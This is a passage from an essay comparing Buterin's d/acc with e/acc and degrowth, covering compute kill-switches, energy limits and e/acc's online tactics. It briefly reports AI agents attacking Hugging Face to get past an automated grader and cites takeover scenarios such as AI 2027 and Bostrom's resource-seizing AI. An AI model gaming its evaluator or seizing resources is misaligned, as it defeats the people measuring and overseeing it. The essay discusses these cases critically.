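Buterin likes liability because it doesn't depend on guessing what dangerous AI will look like. California's 2024 bill SB-1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. By the end of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a leading model for a reported $6 million, far below that threshold. But liability does little to restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

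If Buterin were convinced that the world needed stronger measures, he would want a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. With 1 per cent of the usual computing power, a three-month training run would take 25 years. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that let it run only if it received three signatures each week from major international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so the signatories could not punish one company or exempt a favoured army. Home computers would not need signatures.

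This is far from the world government that Hsu and Verdon feared, because using the switch would not give its holders any AI of their own. But every signatory would have a veto, so hackers could shut down the world's data centres by disabling just one signatory. Hardware already in use would lack the lock, and an army might order new hardware without it. Buterin calls both proposals stopgaps, since he expects that within about five years a laptop will do whatever a supercomputer can do now. He wants to use the time they gain to build defences.

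### A model that finds software flaws

Air filters are easy to place in the table, but a model that finds flaws in software, such as Anthropic's Mythos, is much harder to place because both attackers and defenders can use it.

Suppose a company uses the model on a new program before releasing it, and repairs 90 of its 100 flaws. A thief who later runs the same model on the program will find few flaws left to exploit, so the model has helped defence more than attack. But if hospitals already run the program and are slow to repair it, the model helps the thief more until they do. So its place in the table depends on who uses it and when.

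Giving maintainers the model a few months before everyone else would favour defence, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a maintainer, which would bring back some central control. Buterin's two aims, defence and decentralisation, conflict here, although they support each other in most of his examples.

Formal verification, which Buterin also recommends, fits d/acc better. Programmers use it to prove mathematically that a program always obeys a stated rule, such as never sending a patient's records to someone without a password. An attacker gains very little from the proof. But the proof covers only the rules that somebody thought to state, and an AI that is good at proving programs correct may also be good at finding flaws in other programs.

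### Can anyone sort technologies in advance?

Nielsen expects the sorting to be very difficult, because most technologies have both kinds of use. He notes that many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and that a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, though nobody would call a vaccine a weapon. Defences can also help an attacker. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that could stop its enemy's missiles might dare to strike first.

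Funders can still pay for clean air and secure software without settling the difficult cases. But AI that can do almost any task is the most difficult case, and also the technology e/acc most wants to speed up. Buterin would steer it towards tools that people guide closely, and eventually towards devices that link AI with the brain, so that people remain part of any superintelligence. Nielsen doubts that this would keep most people in control. Anyone may change an open-source web browser, he says, but in practice only a tiny fraction of people can, and everyone else uses what those people give them.

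### Who chooses the winners?

A supporter of e/acc can object that somebody still has to decide which technologies deserve help, and that this brings back the central planner. Buterin has spent years looking for ways to spread such decisions among many people. One is quadratic funding, which uses a shared pool of money to top up small donations. If donors give c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

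(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

as long as the pool is large enough. A hundred people who give $1 each bring a project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 brings it only $100. Buterin accepts the criticism that this becomes a popularity contest, in which essential software that nobody sees gets nothing. In deep funding, his newer scheme, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models fill in the comparisons that the jurors have no time for, and the organisers combine the models in whatever way best matches the jurors' answers.

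These schemes answer e/acc's objection where d/acc only funds projects, but they don't help much with stopping something harmful. Buterin once let donors pay to reduce a project's funding and recalls, in a passage Nielsen quotes, that "lots of people hated it". He concluded that groups are much worse at responding to harms than at rewarding benefits, which is one reason even very democratic organisations often leave decisions about harms to a central board. His switch for AI chips would need the kind of international bodies that Verdon distrusts.

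### Would defence keep up?

Many safety researchers have a different worry, that defences may fail against an AI much cleverer than the people who built them. Buterin takes comfort from history, in which each generation of technology has caused problems that the next one solved, as with smog and the hole in the ozone layer. But people had time to correct those mistakes, and they might not get a second attempt with a superhuman AI.

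Nielsen adds the possibility of "recipes for ruin", technologies that could wreck civilisation and would be trivial to make once somebody knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible unless such recipes exist. In that case, he thinks the only sensible protection is not to discover them, and d/acc includes no plan for that.

Buterin returned to the question in July 2025, in a reply to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He objected that the AI in the story becomes enormously more powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argued that medicine as advanced as the story's would also give people much better protection against disease. This is a fair criticism, but people would have to install the protection before the attack. Refitting the ventilation in a country's schools takes years, far longer than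 the hours a company needs to copy an AI model.

Buterin has since said openly that he would like more time. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that in his 2026 debate with Verdon he called an eight-year path to human-level AI safer than a four-year one.

### What has come of it, and Verdon's reply

Much of the work that Buterin counts as d/acc, including Community Notes, began before he invented the name. The label has helped people in separate fields find one another. In November 2024 Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, held a one-day d/acc summit on subjects ranging from biological defence to brain technology. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) brought Buterin together with the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. 80,000 Hours also mentions def/acc, a programme for new companies at the startup investor Entrepreneur First.

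Buterin's philanthropic fund, Balvi, has given grants to open-source projects. In January 2025 he reported progress on vaccines that anyone can inspect and on identity cards that use zero-knowledge proofs. He gave no measure of how much safer this work had made people, and he conceded that the leading projects in most d/acc fields were still proprietary. Hayashida (2026), in a Japanese-language report for Coinspeaker, describes a February 2026 post in which Buterin set out a plan for people to run AI models on their own devices and pay for outside AI services anonymously. In the same post, Buterin rejected the idea that whoever builds advanced AI first wins, and said that direction matters more than speed.

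Like Buterin, Verdon wants people to own their AI, and about 18 minutes of the 2026 debate on the a16z crypto show were set aside for open source, open hardware and AI that runs locally. But he disagrees with Buterin about steering technology. According to the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Verdon argues that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any regulation or technical constraint can concentrate it.

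Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he doubts this because AIs that help to improve themselves might grow faster than exponentially. If rival AIs all grow exponentially at the same rate, a company with a 10 per cent lead keeps that lead. But suppose each AI's growth rate rises in proportion to its capability. By the time the second-best AI is ten times as capable as when it started, the one that began 10 per cent ahead is eleven times as capable as its rival. Open competition would then have produced the huge gap in capability that Verdon considers the greatest danger.

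## Unlimited growth and the degrowth objection

Buterin is one of many critics of e/acc who like technology. Many of the AI-safety advocates e/acc supporters call "decels" want faster growth in almost everything except the most advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, long one of the largest funders of AI safety research, announced a $120 million fund in March 2025 to speed up economic growth and scientific progress.

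The degrowth movement gets the same label but has a separate programme. It comes from ecological economics, which treats the economy as part of the natural world and dependent on it for energy and materials. Degrowth supporters think rich countries already use too much of both, so they would object to e/acc even if AI were perfectly safe.

### What degrowth and post-growth mean

Jason Hickel, one of degrowth's best-known advocates, defines it as a planned reduction in energy and material use that brings the economy back into balance with nature while reducing inequality and improving people's lives. He proposes it for rich countries. Their gross domestic product (GDP) would probably fall, but he treats that as a side effect.

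Post-growth is a broader term, which O'Neill and colleagues define as covering views that reject GDP growth as a goal for wealthy nations. They give three reasons for rejecting that goal: economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, and growth in rich countries is slowing anyway.

The second reason is open to dispute. In 2023 the psychologists Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found that happiness kept rising with income for most people in a large American sample. But each doubling of income came with roughly the same gain in happiness, so an extra $10,000 does far more for a poor family than for a rich one.

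### Ten times more energy every century

Jezos and bayeslord want civilisation to find and use free energy "at grander and grander scales". The physicist Tom Murphy has worked out how long that could continue. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math, he noted that American energy use had grown by about 2.9 per cent a year since 1650. He lowered the rate to 2.3 per cent, which every century multiplies energy use by ten and raises a civilisation's Kardashev score by a tenth of a point.

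If people use 2 × 10¹³ watts today, then after t years they will use

P = 2 × 10¹³ × 1.023^t

About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight strike the Earth, roughly 8,700 times the power people use. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would match that sunlight in ln(8,700)/ln(1.023), or about 400 years, and the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, in about 1,350. Murphy adds in *Limits to economic growth* that people would need the output of every star in the Milky Way some 1,100 years after that, although light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

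He does not expect any of this to happen. He called his assumptions "deeply flawed" in 2011, and he points out that growth in energy use has been slowing for 50 years. The calculation rules out growth at this rate for ever, but it doesn't establish when growth should stop.

### Waste heat

The Earth would become too hot before people ran out of sunlight. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it first moves a car or runs a chip. The planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. Extra heat therefore raises the temperature until the outflow matches the inflow again. Murphy's simplified version is

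T = [(S + w) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

T is the surface temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 961 watts for each square metre of the disc it presents to the Sun, and w is waste heat measured in the same way. The constant σ, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, relates temperature to radiation, and the 33 degrees allow for the natural greenhouse effect. Starting from 2 × 10¹³ watts, the formula gives:

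| Years from now | Energy use in watts | Compared with sunlight striking Earth | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.01 per cent | 0.01°C |
| 100 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.1 per cent | 0.1°C |
| 200 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1 per cent | 1°C |
| 300 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 12 per cent | 10°C |
| 400 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 115 per cent | 70°C |

The oceans would reach boiling point soon after the time shown in the table's last row. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) puts the limit nearer 300 years, because climate models suggest that 10 to 21 per cent more sunlight would be enough to start a runaway greenhouse effect. Balbi and Lingam (2024) apply the same reasoning to Earth-like planets whose inhabitants keep increasing their energy use exponentially.

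Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception, since much of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the planet anyway, but they are limited by space. Murphy estimated that panels covering all the world's land could supply about 7,000 trillion watts. Energy use growing at 2.3 per cent a year would reach that level in about 260 years.

Some accelerationists want energy use to grow much faster. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) proposed raising everyone to "the energy consumption level we have" and then multiplying it by 1,000. Bradley (2023) quoted the passage approvingly on a free-market energy blog. Americans use roughly 10,000 watts each. Eight billion people using 1,000 times as much would need 8 × 10¹⁶ watts, nearly half the sunlight that strikes the Earth. If they released all of it on Earth, Murphy's formula implies more than 30°C of warming.

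### Moving growth into space

E/acc's founders have an answer to the waste-heat limit in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which urges people to seek energy beyond the planet and the solar system because "most free energy lies outwards". This works as physics, since Abbot and Malani accept that the limit would not apply to a civilisation that had spread beyond Earth. They add that moving power generation or industry into space might be enough, even if people stayed here.

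It doesn't help much with the coming century. At 2.3 per cent growth, waste heat would warm the planet by only about 0.1°C by the 2120s, although it can matter sooner in particular places. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* cites a forecast that energy dissipated from cities will add 0.4 to 0.9°C to surface temperatures on a continental scale by 2100. The larger dangers over that period are carbon dioxide, deforestation and species extinction. People would also still need to grow food and heat homes on the ground.

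Industry in orbit is also tiny so far. The International Space Station's solar arrays supply roughly 100 kilowatts. A large AI data centre can need more than 100 megawatts, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), or about 1,000 times as much. Google plans to launch two test satellites carrying AI chips by early 2027. Even if orbital computing grows quickly after that, it won't clean up the steel and cement industries in time to affect the climate of the 2040s.

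### Getting richer without using more energy

Economists usually answer Murphy by appealing to *decoupling*, in which GDP grows faster than energy use or pollution, rather than to growth beyond Earth. Decoupling is relative if pollution still rises, but more slowly than GDP, and absolute if pollution falls while GDP rises.

Abbot and Malani separate the causes of rising energy use:

growth in power use = growth in population + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of power

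From 1965 to 2020, population grew by about 1.5 per cent a year and income per person by about 1.7 per cent, while the energy used per unit of output fell by about 1.2 per cent, so power use grew by about 2 per cent a year. If population stopped growing, as demographers expect it to within decades, and energy use per unit of output kept falling at the same rate, incomes could rise by 1.2 per cent a year with no increase in power use.

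Murphy doubts that output per unit of power can keep growing by 1.2 per cent a year. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 per cent of their electricity into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) notes that airliners had barely improved on the Boeing 747 of 1970. But people can get more value from the same energy by changing what they buy. Abbot and Malani give the example of television, which lets one performance entertain millions. At 1.2 per cent a year, output per unit of power would triple in a century, which seems feasible. Over 1,000 years it would rise about 150,000-fold, and nobody can say what such an economy would sell.

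Murphy's other objection is about prices. If half the economy depends on physical resources and only the other half keeps growing, the physical share falls to about 5 per cent after a century and 0.5 per cent after two. Food and fuel would then cost almost nothing relative to people's incomes. Murphy finds this absurd, because one rich person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. But the share of American household budgets spent on food has fallen from over 40 per cent in 1901 to under 15 per cent now, without anyone cornering the wheat market. Anyone who tried to buy up the supply would have to outbid neighbours who had grown rich too. Murphy's objection is stronger where supply is fixed and demand keeps rising, as with land in a crowded city.

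Decoupling doesn't help Verdon much, though, because a society that became ten times richer on the same power would not move up the Kardashev scale. So an economist who defends growth against Murphy is defending something different from what e/acc's founders want.

### What countries have managed so far

Some countries have cut their carbon emissions while their GDP grew, which is called absolute decoupling. Britain has cut its territorial greenhouse-gas emissions by about half since 1990, while its economy has grown by roughly 80 per cent. Some of the reduction came from importing goods that Britain used to make, but emissions that include those from imports have also fallen since 2007. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists who track emissions, reported in November 2025 that 35 countries had reduced fossil-fuel emissions over the previous decade while their economies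 grew, about twice as many as a decade earlier.

The same scientists projected that global fossil-fuel emissions would rise by 1.1 per cent in 2025 to a record 38.1 billion tonnes. Even the countries that have decoupled are cutting emissions slowly. Hickel and Jefim Vogel, one of O'Neill's co-authors, examined 11 rich countries that achieved absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019. At the rates they achieved in that period, those countries would need more than 200 years on average to cut their emissions by 95 per cent.

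The evidence that economies can grow while using fewer materials is weaker still. A 2020 review of 835 studies, on which O'Neill and colleagues rely, found that absolute decoupling was rare. The world's extraction of materials has more than tripled since 1970. Growth does not always raise emissions, but nobody has yet shown that the world can grow and cut emissions fast enough to meet its climate targets.

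Clean energy is the growth side's best reason to expect faster progress. Solar panels have become about 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of the total number installed, which is a good example of what accelerationists say about learning by building. But early demand depended heavily on German subsidies, which e/acc's founders would presumably have called top-down control.

### Would AI inherit the goal of growth?

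O'Neill and colleagues extend this dispute to AI. They argue that companies developing AI in an economy whose goal is endless growth will in effect train it to pursue endless growth too. A superintelligent system might then treat people as little more than resources for its own expansion.

They don't test this claim, and it is doubtful as a description of training. Companies train language models to predict text, then reward them for completing tasks or giving answers that people like. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get past an automated marker, and a workers' co-operative that used the same tests might have produced agents that behaved the same way.

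The claim is more convincing when applied to companies. A firm that has promised its investors growth has a reason to shorten its safety tests and to sell agents that work without supervision. O'Neill and colleagues say that competition, profit and speed conflict with safety, and they propose reducing the pressure by turning the main laboratories into non-profits with collective ownership. That could help, but governments in an arms race can rush just as much, even though they have no shareholders.

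Most of the article's data concerns other points. O'Neill and colleagues calculate that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024, which shows how fast AI is growing but not what goals it will have. They also compared 417 occupations. In estimates from 2013, the jobs most exposed to automation were the least satisfying, but in estimates from 2023 that pattern had disappeared. This supports their worry that AI may now take over work people enjoy, although the satisfaction survey is more than ten years old and a machine that can speed up a job may not replace the person who does it.

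They also complain that e/acc would manage twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system and "completely neglects" social innovation. They overlook the founders' interest in network states, which would compete to find better ways of governing. They argue more convincingly that markets respond to wants advertisers have helped create, so a company can make a fortune from an app that keeps teenagers scrolling.

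O'Neill and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might one day replace prices by working out what people need and how to supply it, with citizens voting on the options. They think this could overcome the old objection that planning an economy takes too much computation. But Hayek's objection was mainly about knowledge that nobody ever writes down. An AI could ask people what they want, but it would learn less from their answers than from what they give up to get it. The would-be tyrants Verdon fears would also want to control such a system.

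### Data centres and the rebound effect

When a factory halves the energy it needs to make a chair, chairs become cheaper and people buy more of them. If sales rise by 50 per cent, the factory's energy use falls by a quarter instead of a half. This is the *rebound effect*. If sales more than double, the factory uses more energy than before. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. O'Neill and colleagues expect the rebound effect to more than cancel out any energy AI saves.

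AI's electricity use fits the pattern. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. People ran more tasks and moved to heavier ones, such as generating video, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. These figures can't show how much of the increase came from greater efficiency, because AI also became more useful at the same time.

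Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Their consumption grew 17 per cent that year, against 3 per cent for electricity as a whole, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency projects that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly 3 per cent of the total and slightly more than Japan uses today. This demand is a serious problem for towns whose power lines are already at capacity, but a modest part of the world's climate problem.

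The larger environmental risk would come from AI making the whole economy grow faster. O'Neill and colleagues include a scenario, based on Aschenbrenner's forecasts, in which GDP grows by 30 per cent a year. After a decade it would be nearly 14 times as large, and energy use per dollar of GDP would have to fall by 93 per cent to keep total energy use level. The IEA's modelling finds a far smaller effect, with AI-driven growth raising world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, because most of the growth would be in office work and similar services. But the agency modelled productivity gains task by task, so its estimate is of little use for predicting the effects of superintelligence. O'Neill and colleagues are right about what explosive growth could do to the environment, but we can still only guess whether AI will cause such growth.

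### Caps, sufficiency and the commons

O'Neill and colleagues propose resource caps because caps still work when efficiency gains lead to rebound. If a government limits the electricity that data centres may use, better chips let them do more computing but not exceed the limit. Taxes on energy or pollution are an alternative that would let the most valuable uses continue at a higher price.

A cap on energy use would be a much weaker safety measure, because better technology would erode it, as it would a limit on the size of data centres. If the energy needed for each task keeps falling tenfold a year, a company with a fixed supply of electricity could run ten times as many tasks next year. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest limiting computing power directly.

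They would also replace optimising with *satisficing*, reaching an adequate level on several measures without pushing any to an extreme. Their guide is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut". Its inner ring marks the least people need, such as food and education, and its outer ring marks how much damage the planet can bear. A surplus on one measure cannot make up for a shortfall on another.

This is a sensible goal for a government, but it may not make an AI safe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that a machine told to make a fixed number of paperclips might still seize resources to keep checking its count. An AI told to give everyone enough food could take over the world's farms to make sure it succeeded. O'Neill and colleagues would reduce this danger by favouring AI tools that answer questions over agents that act on their own, which would mean giving up some of the products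 customers most want.

Their other proposal is to govern AI as a global commons, a resource that its users manage together. They draw on Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for showing that communities can do this without a private owner or a central ruler. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Counting AI chips in rival countries would be much harder than counting a neighbour's cows, though inspectors might manage it for the largest data centres.

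Verdon might like Ostrom's approach because it spreads authority among many overlapping groups. But O'Neill and colleagues also see a strong case for nationalising AI development or moving it into one international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Either would concentrate AI in the way Verdon most wants to prevent.

### The case for growth

By the World Bank's measure, the number of people living in extreme poverty fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to about 800 million in 2025. The largest reduction came in China, whose economy grew very fast. Public health campaigns and foreign aid also saved many lives, but no large country has escaped mass poverty without growth.

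Redistribution alone could not replace growth. If everyone received an equal share of current world output, each person would have a little over $20,000 a year, adjusted for prices. That would transform life in Malawi, but it is less than a third of the American average, and O'Neill and colleagues themselves say that billions of people can't meet their essential needs today. Degrowth's supporters answer that only rich countries should shrink, leaving room for poorer ones to grow, but poor countries sell to rich ones. Bangladesh earns most of its export income from clothes, largely bought by Europeans and Americans, and its garment workers would be among the first to lose their jobs if those customers bought less.

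Contraction is also politically difficult. Greece's economy shrank by about a quarter after 2008, and at the worst point more than one worker in four was unemployed. Degrowth's supporters say that this was an accident in an economy built to grow, and that they would plan the change and guarantee everyone a job. The distinction is fair, but no country has tried a planned contraction, and governments have struggled to impose much smaller sacrifices. In 2018 the French government planned to raise fuel taxes by a few cents a litre, and abandoned the increase after weeks of "yellow vest" protests.

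Murphy thinks growth must end, but he understands why people are attached to it. He writes that the promise of a bigger pie spares them the argument over how to divide it. Pensions, mortgages and government debts are all based on the assumption that growth will continue, and he warns that a panicked departure from growth could cause needless suffering.

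## Slogans, pseudonyms and the spread online

E/acc's supporters can call both Murphy and Yudkowsky "decels", although Murphy worries about endless growth and Yudkowsky about superintelligent machines. The insult is short enough for a reply on Twitter, unlike a discussion of waste heat. E/acc spread largely through such words and jokes.

### What each slogan leaves out

The movement's name is a parody of effective altruism, and its founders took the word "effective" without adopting the habit of measuring results. The name lets supporters imply that speeding up technology works without having to show it. The pseudonym "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, contains no such claim, but it also helps its user avoid scrutiny, because people rarely ask for evidence from someone who seems to be joking.

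Supporters put "e/acc" after their names or in their profiles to show that they side with people who build things. The format is older than the movement. Earlier accelerationists wrote "l/acc" for left-wing accelerationism and "r/acc" for right-wing accelerationism. People who use the label don't have to say which parts of the doctrine they accept, so someone who wants faster approval of new drugs and someone who looks forward to machine successors can both use it.

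The label soon had imitations, including Buterin's d/acc. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés counted at least seven variants of e/acc in December 2023 and quoted a Twitter user who called such labels "pronouns for tech people". She also cites Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory and compares the label to naming one's college in a profile. Thelot thinks that people want to belong to something larger that reflects well on them, and that e/acc also gives them a common enemy.

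The slogan "Accelerate or die", which Lonsdale used as a podcast title, means that whatever stops adapting disappears. It leaves out who would die, how soon, and whether going somewhat slower would kill anyone. Verdon described it to Hsu as a process in which slow movers "get faded out". That is a much milder claim, since a newspaper can go bankrupt for ignoring the internet without any of its readers dying.

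Another popular slogan is "just build". The New Atlantis quotes an anonymous supporter who urges people to build a family, a startup, a spaceship or a robot, and says that "existence will take care of the rest". This is good advice for someone who spends all day arguing online, but it applies to casinos as well as hospitals, and it lets the speaker avoid saying which things are worth building.

"Doomer" implies that a person's fear of AI comes from a gloomy temperament, so the speaker doesn't have to discuss how likely a catastrophe is. Verdon told Hsu that when a doomer approaches him at a party, he first asks whether they have an anxiety disorder. He was joking, and went on to give arguments, but the joke also attributes the fear to temperament, and an anxious person may still be right about the risk.

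"Decel" implies that anyone who wants to slow one technology opposes progress in general. A variant, "safetycel", takes its ending from "incel", an online term for men who resent being unable to find a sexual partner. Critics have used "decel" too, as in 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

### Joking and meaning it

Jezos admitted that his first announcement was partly a joke, but he and his co-founders also meant much of what they wrote. This mixture helps a new movement because people can repeat a strange idea without committing themselves to it, and those who come to believe it can drop the irony later. It also makes the idea harder to criticise. Someone who posts about the "will of the universe" can tell critics that only a humourless person would take it literally, and still use it as an argument among friends.

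The joke can also fail outside the group. In March 2023 the musician Grimes, who is friendly with many people in technology, warned e/acc's founders about this in a Twitter Space. "You are freaking people out," she told them, according to The New Atlantis. She said powerful people were watching, and that the founders were causing panic at non-profit organisations and prompting calls for the government regulation they wanted to prevent.

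### Playing to the ranking system

Verdon now says the exaggeration was deliberate, a response to a ranking system that rewarded outrage as much as agreement. Under that system, he says, opinion on any subject clustered at two opposite extremes. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one in early 2023 and similarly found that the ranked feed showed people more posts that expressed anger or attacked the other side.

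Verdon reasoned that a moderate reply to the AI doomers would go unnoticed between the clusters, so he had what he calls an "instrumental character" argue the opposite extreme. He also posted in volume, because a long, careful post took him a lot of time and got few views, whereas he could publish about 100 short ones in a day and reach many more people.

He called this a "memetic war for real estate in people's minds", meaning a contest over which ideas people remember and repeat. He expected policy to follow, because he thinks it drifts towards where opinions cluster. Suppose a politician aims for the average of the opinions she hears, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 0 is strict control of AI, and ten people argue for 0. If ten newcomers argue for 5, the average rises to 2.5. If they argue for 10, it rises to 5, so newcomers who want 5 can get it by arguing for 10.

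The other side can exaggerate too, and a politician who notices will start to discount what both sides tell her. Exaggeration also hides what the writer believes. Verdon says he is happy to discuss nuances on podcasts, but far more people saw the posts he wrote as Jezos, and they had no way of knowing that the persona was more extreme than he was.

Verdon says critics of the style "can't argue against the results". He believes e/acc stopped governments from over-regulating AI, at least for now. But nobody has measured how much the posts influenced policy, and in the same years companies were lobbying against regulation and many politicians feared falling behind China.

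### The unmasking

On 1 December 2023 Forbes published Baker-White's article identifying Jezos as Verdon. At the magazine's request, the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver had compared recordings of Jezos with talks Verdon had given under his own name. Its director found that the speaker in one recording was nearly three million times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else. Verdon confirmed that he was Jezos, telling Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the algorithm amplified the louder Jezos. The next day he posted a photograph of himself under his real name.

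People disagreed about whether Forbes should have named Verdon, though nobody disputed that it had the right man. Forbes said that naming him was in the public interest because Jezos's influence was growing. Fridman, who interviewed Verdon later that month, called the report a "doxxing article". Doxxing means publishing private information about someone against their will, often in a way that exposes them to harassment. Fortune (2023) wrote that Forbes had published an article "identifying (or 'doxing')" Verdon.

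Pseudonyms have a respectable history in politics. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the American constitution in 1787 and 1788 under the shared name Publius. Verdon reasonably wanted strangers to judge his ideas without knowing his job. His other reason for using a pseudonym was that he felt watched while working at Google's research laboratory, but this no longer applied by late 2023 because he had left to run his own company.

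That company was Forbes's best argument for identifying Verdon. As Jezos, he was urging people to oppose AI regulation while founding a business that would sell AI hardware. Readers could not take that interest into account without knowing who he was. Forbes would have had a much weaker case for identifying a hobbyist with a few hundred followers and nothing to sell.

He kept the Beff Jezos character after his identity was revealed. Deep Tech Week's speaker page, *Beff Jezos*, still bills him under that name and describes it as his online persona. The pseudonym, which he chose to conceal his identity, is now useful publicity for his company.

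### How far it spread

Jezos had about 67,100 Twitter followers in December 2023, according to Santiago Cortés. That number includes journalists and opponents, and it misses supporters who followed other accounts or none. E/acc has no membership to count, and the audiences in the Twitter Spaces are no better as a measure of support, since people could listen out of curiosity.

The profiles of well-known people mattered more than the totals. Andreessen and Tan added "e/acc" to theirs. The New Atlantis also names Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former government official, among the technology figures drawn to the movement. Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 listed Jezos among its "patron saints", alongside Adam Smith and Ada Lovelace. A programmer who added the label could feel allied with people who might fund his company.

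Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer whom Santiago Cortés interviewed, noticed the e/acc label on more and more profiles during 2023. He said the people most attached to it identified strongly as founders or "builders". He also questioned whether so many labels were useful, since people can have opinions without naming themselves after them.

Some of the spread happened in person, as at the San Francisco nightclub party of November 2023, and online shops sell caps and T-shirts with the label. Verdon says that the division became geographical, with startup founders in San Francisco leaning towards e/acc and the rationalists across the bay in Berkeley fearing AI. (Rationalists here are members of an online community devoted to clearer thinking, in which Yudkowsky is a leading figure.)

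Opponents also helped spread the movement. When Jezos announced it in 2022, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru introduced its founders to her readers by calling them "absolutely bonkers" and complaining of their "god complex". National newspapers and magazines began covering the movement in the second half of 2023, when the sudden dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive and the Forbes article gave them recognisable people to write about. By then Jezos was famous for being controversial, and the label was more widely known than most of the arguments behind it.

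### Hyperstition

Verdon justifies spending so much time on slogans with the idea of *hyperstition*, a belief or fiction that helps to make itself true by spreading. The word comes from Land's circle at Warwick in the 1990s, who defined it as an "element of effective culture that makes itself real". Their favourite example was cyberspace, a word the novelist William Gibson invented in the early 1980s for an imaginary world inside computers. Engineers who had read him then tried to build something like it.

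The sociologist Robert Merton had described a more ordinary version, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in 1948. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make its customers withdraw their money, and the bank then fails. But a rumour of an earthquake does not cause one, because a prophecy can fulfil itself only if the actions of people who believe it bring the event about.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent huge sums on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some of the spending was probably unnecessary, but nobody thinks worrying about the fault made it worse.

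Verdon believes that fear of AI works like the bank rumour. He told Hsu that brains steer the world towards the future they expect, just as "the car goes where the eyes look", and that doom would be much less likely if people stopped thinking about it. His example is researchers so preoccupied with dangerous viruses that they create one and let it escape. This is a real danger. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to one from the 1950s, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial.

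Whether fear of a disaster makes it more likely depends on what people do about that fear. The virus researchers in his example cause the disaster because they handle viruses, while a family that worries about fire and buys a smoke alarm is safer.

He applies the idea to hope as well, saying that he had to be a "slightly insane optimist" to try to reinvent the computer chip, and that otherwise nobody would have built his version for perhaps 20 years. Founders do need to believe in a company before they start it, but about half of new American businesses close within five years, and most of their founders were presumably optimists too.

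### Did fear create the AI laboratories?

The historical half of Verdon's charge is that doomers described human-level AI so vividly that ambitious people decided to build it. He says the leaders of AI laboratories saw an extremely valuable product and then recruited clever people who were already obsessed with the subject.

The history largely supports his claim. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped organise. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in human-level AI and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded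 Anthropic in 2021.

It is harder to say how much difference this made. Google already had a large AI research group, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Chips were also getting faster. Companies would probably have built such models without the doomers, though perhaps several years later.

The history is also in tension with e/acc's praise of speed. If fear of AI sped up its development, accelerationists have reason to be grateful for that fear, and Verdon does credit the doomers with starting the current boom. Someone who shares the fear would instead conclude that people who think a technology could kill everyone should not found companies to build it. Yudkowsky agrees and wants a ban.

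Verdon makes the same charge about Mythos, saying that Anthropic trained the model for cyber warfare because the company was preoccupied with bad outcomes. He offers no evidence for this, and a model that gets very good at writing software usually gets better at finding flaws in it too.

### Do frightening stories make frightening machines?

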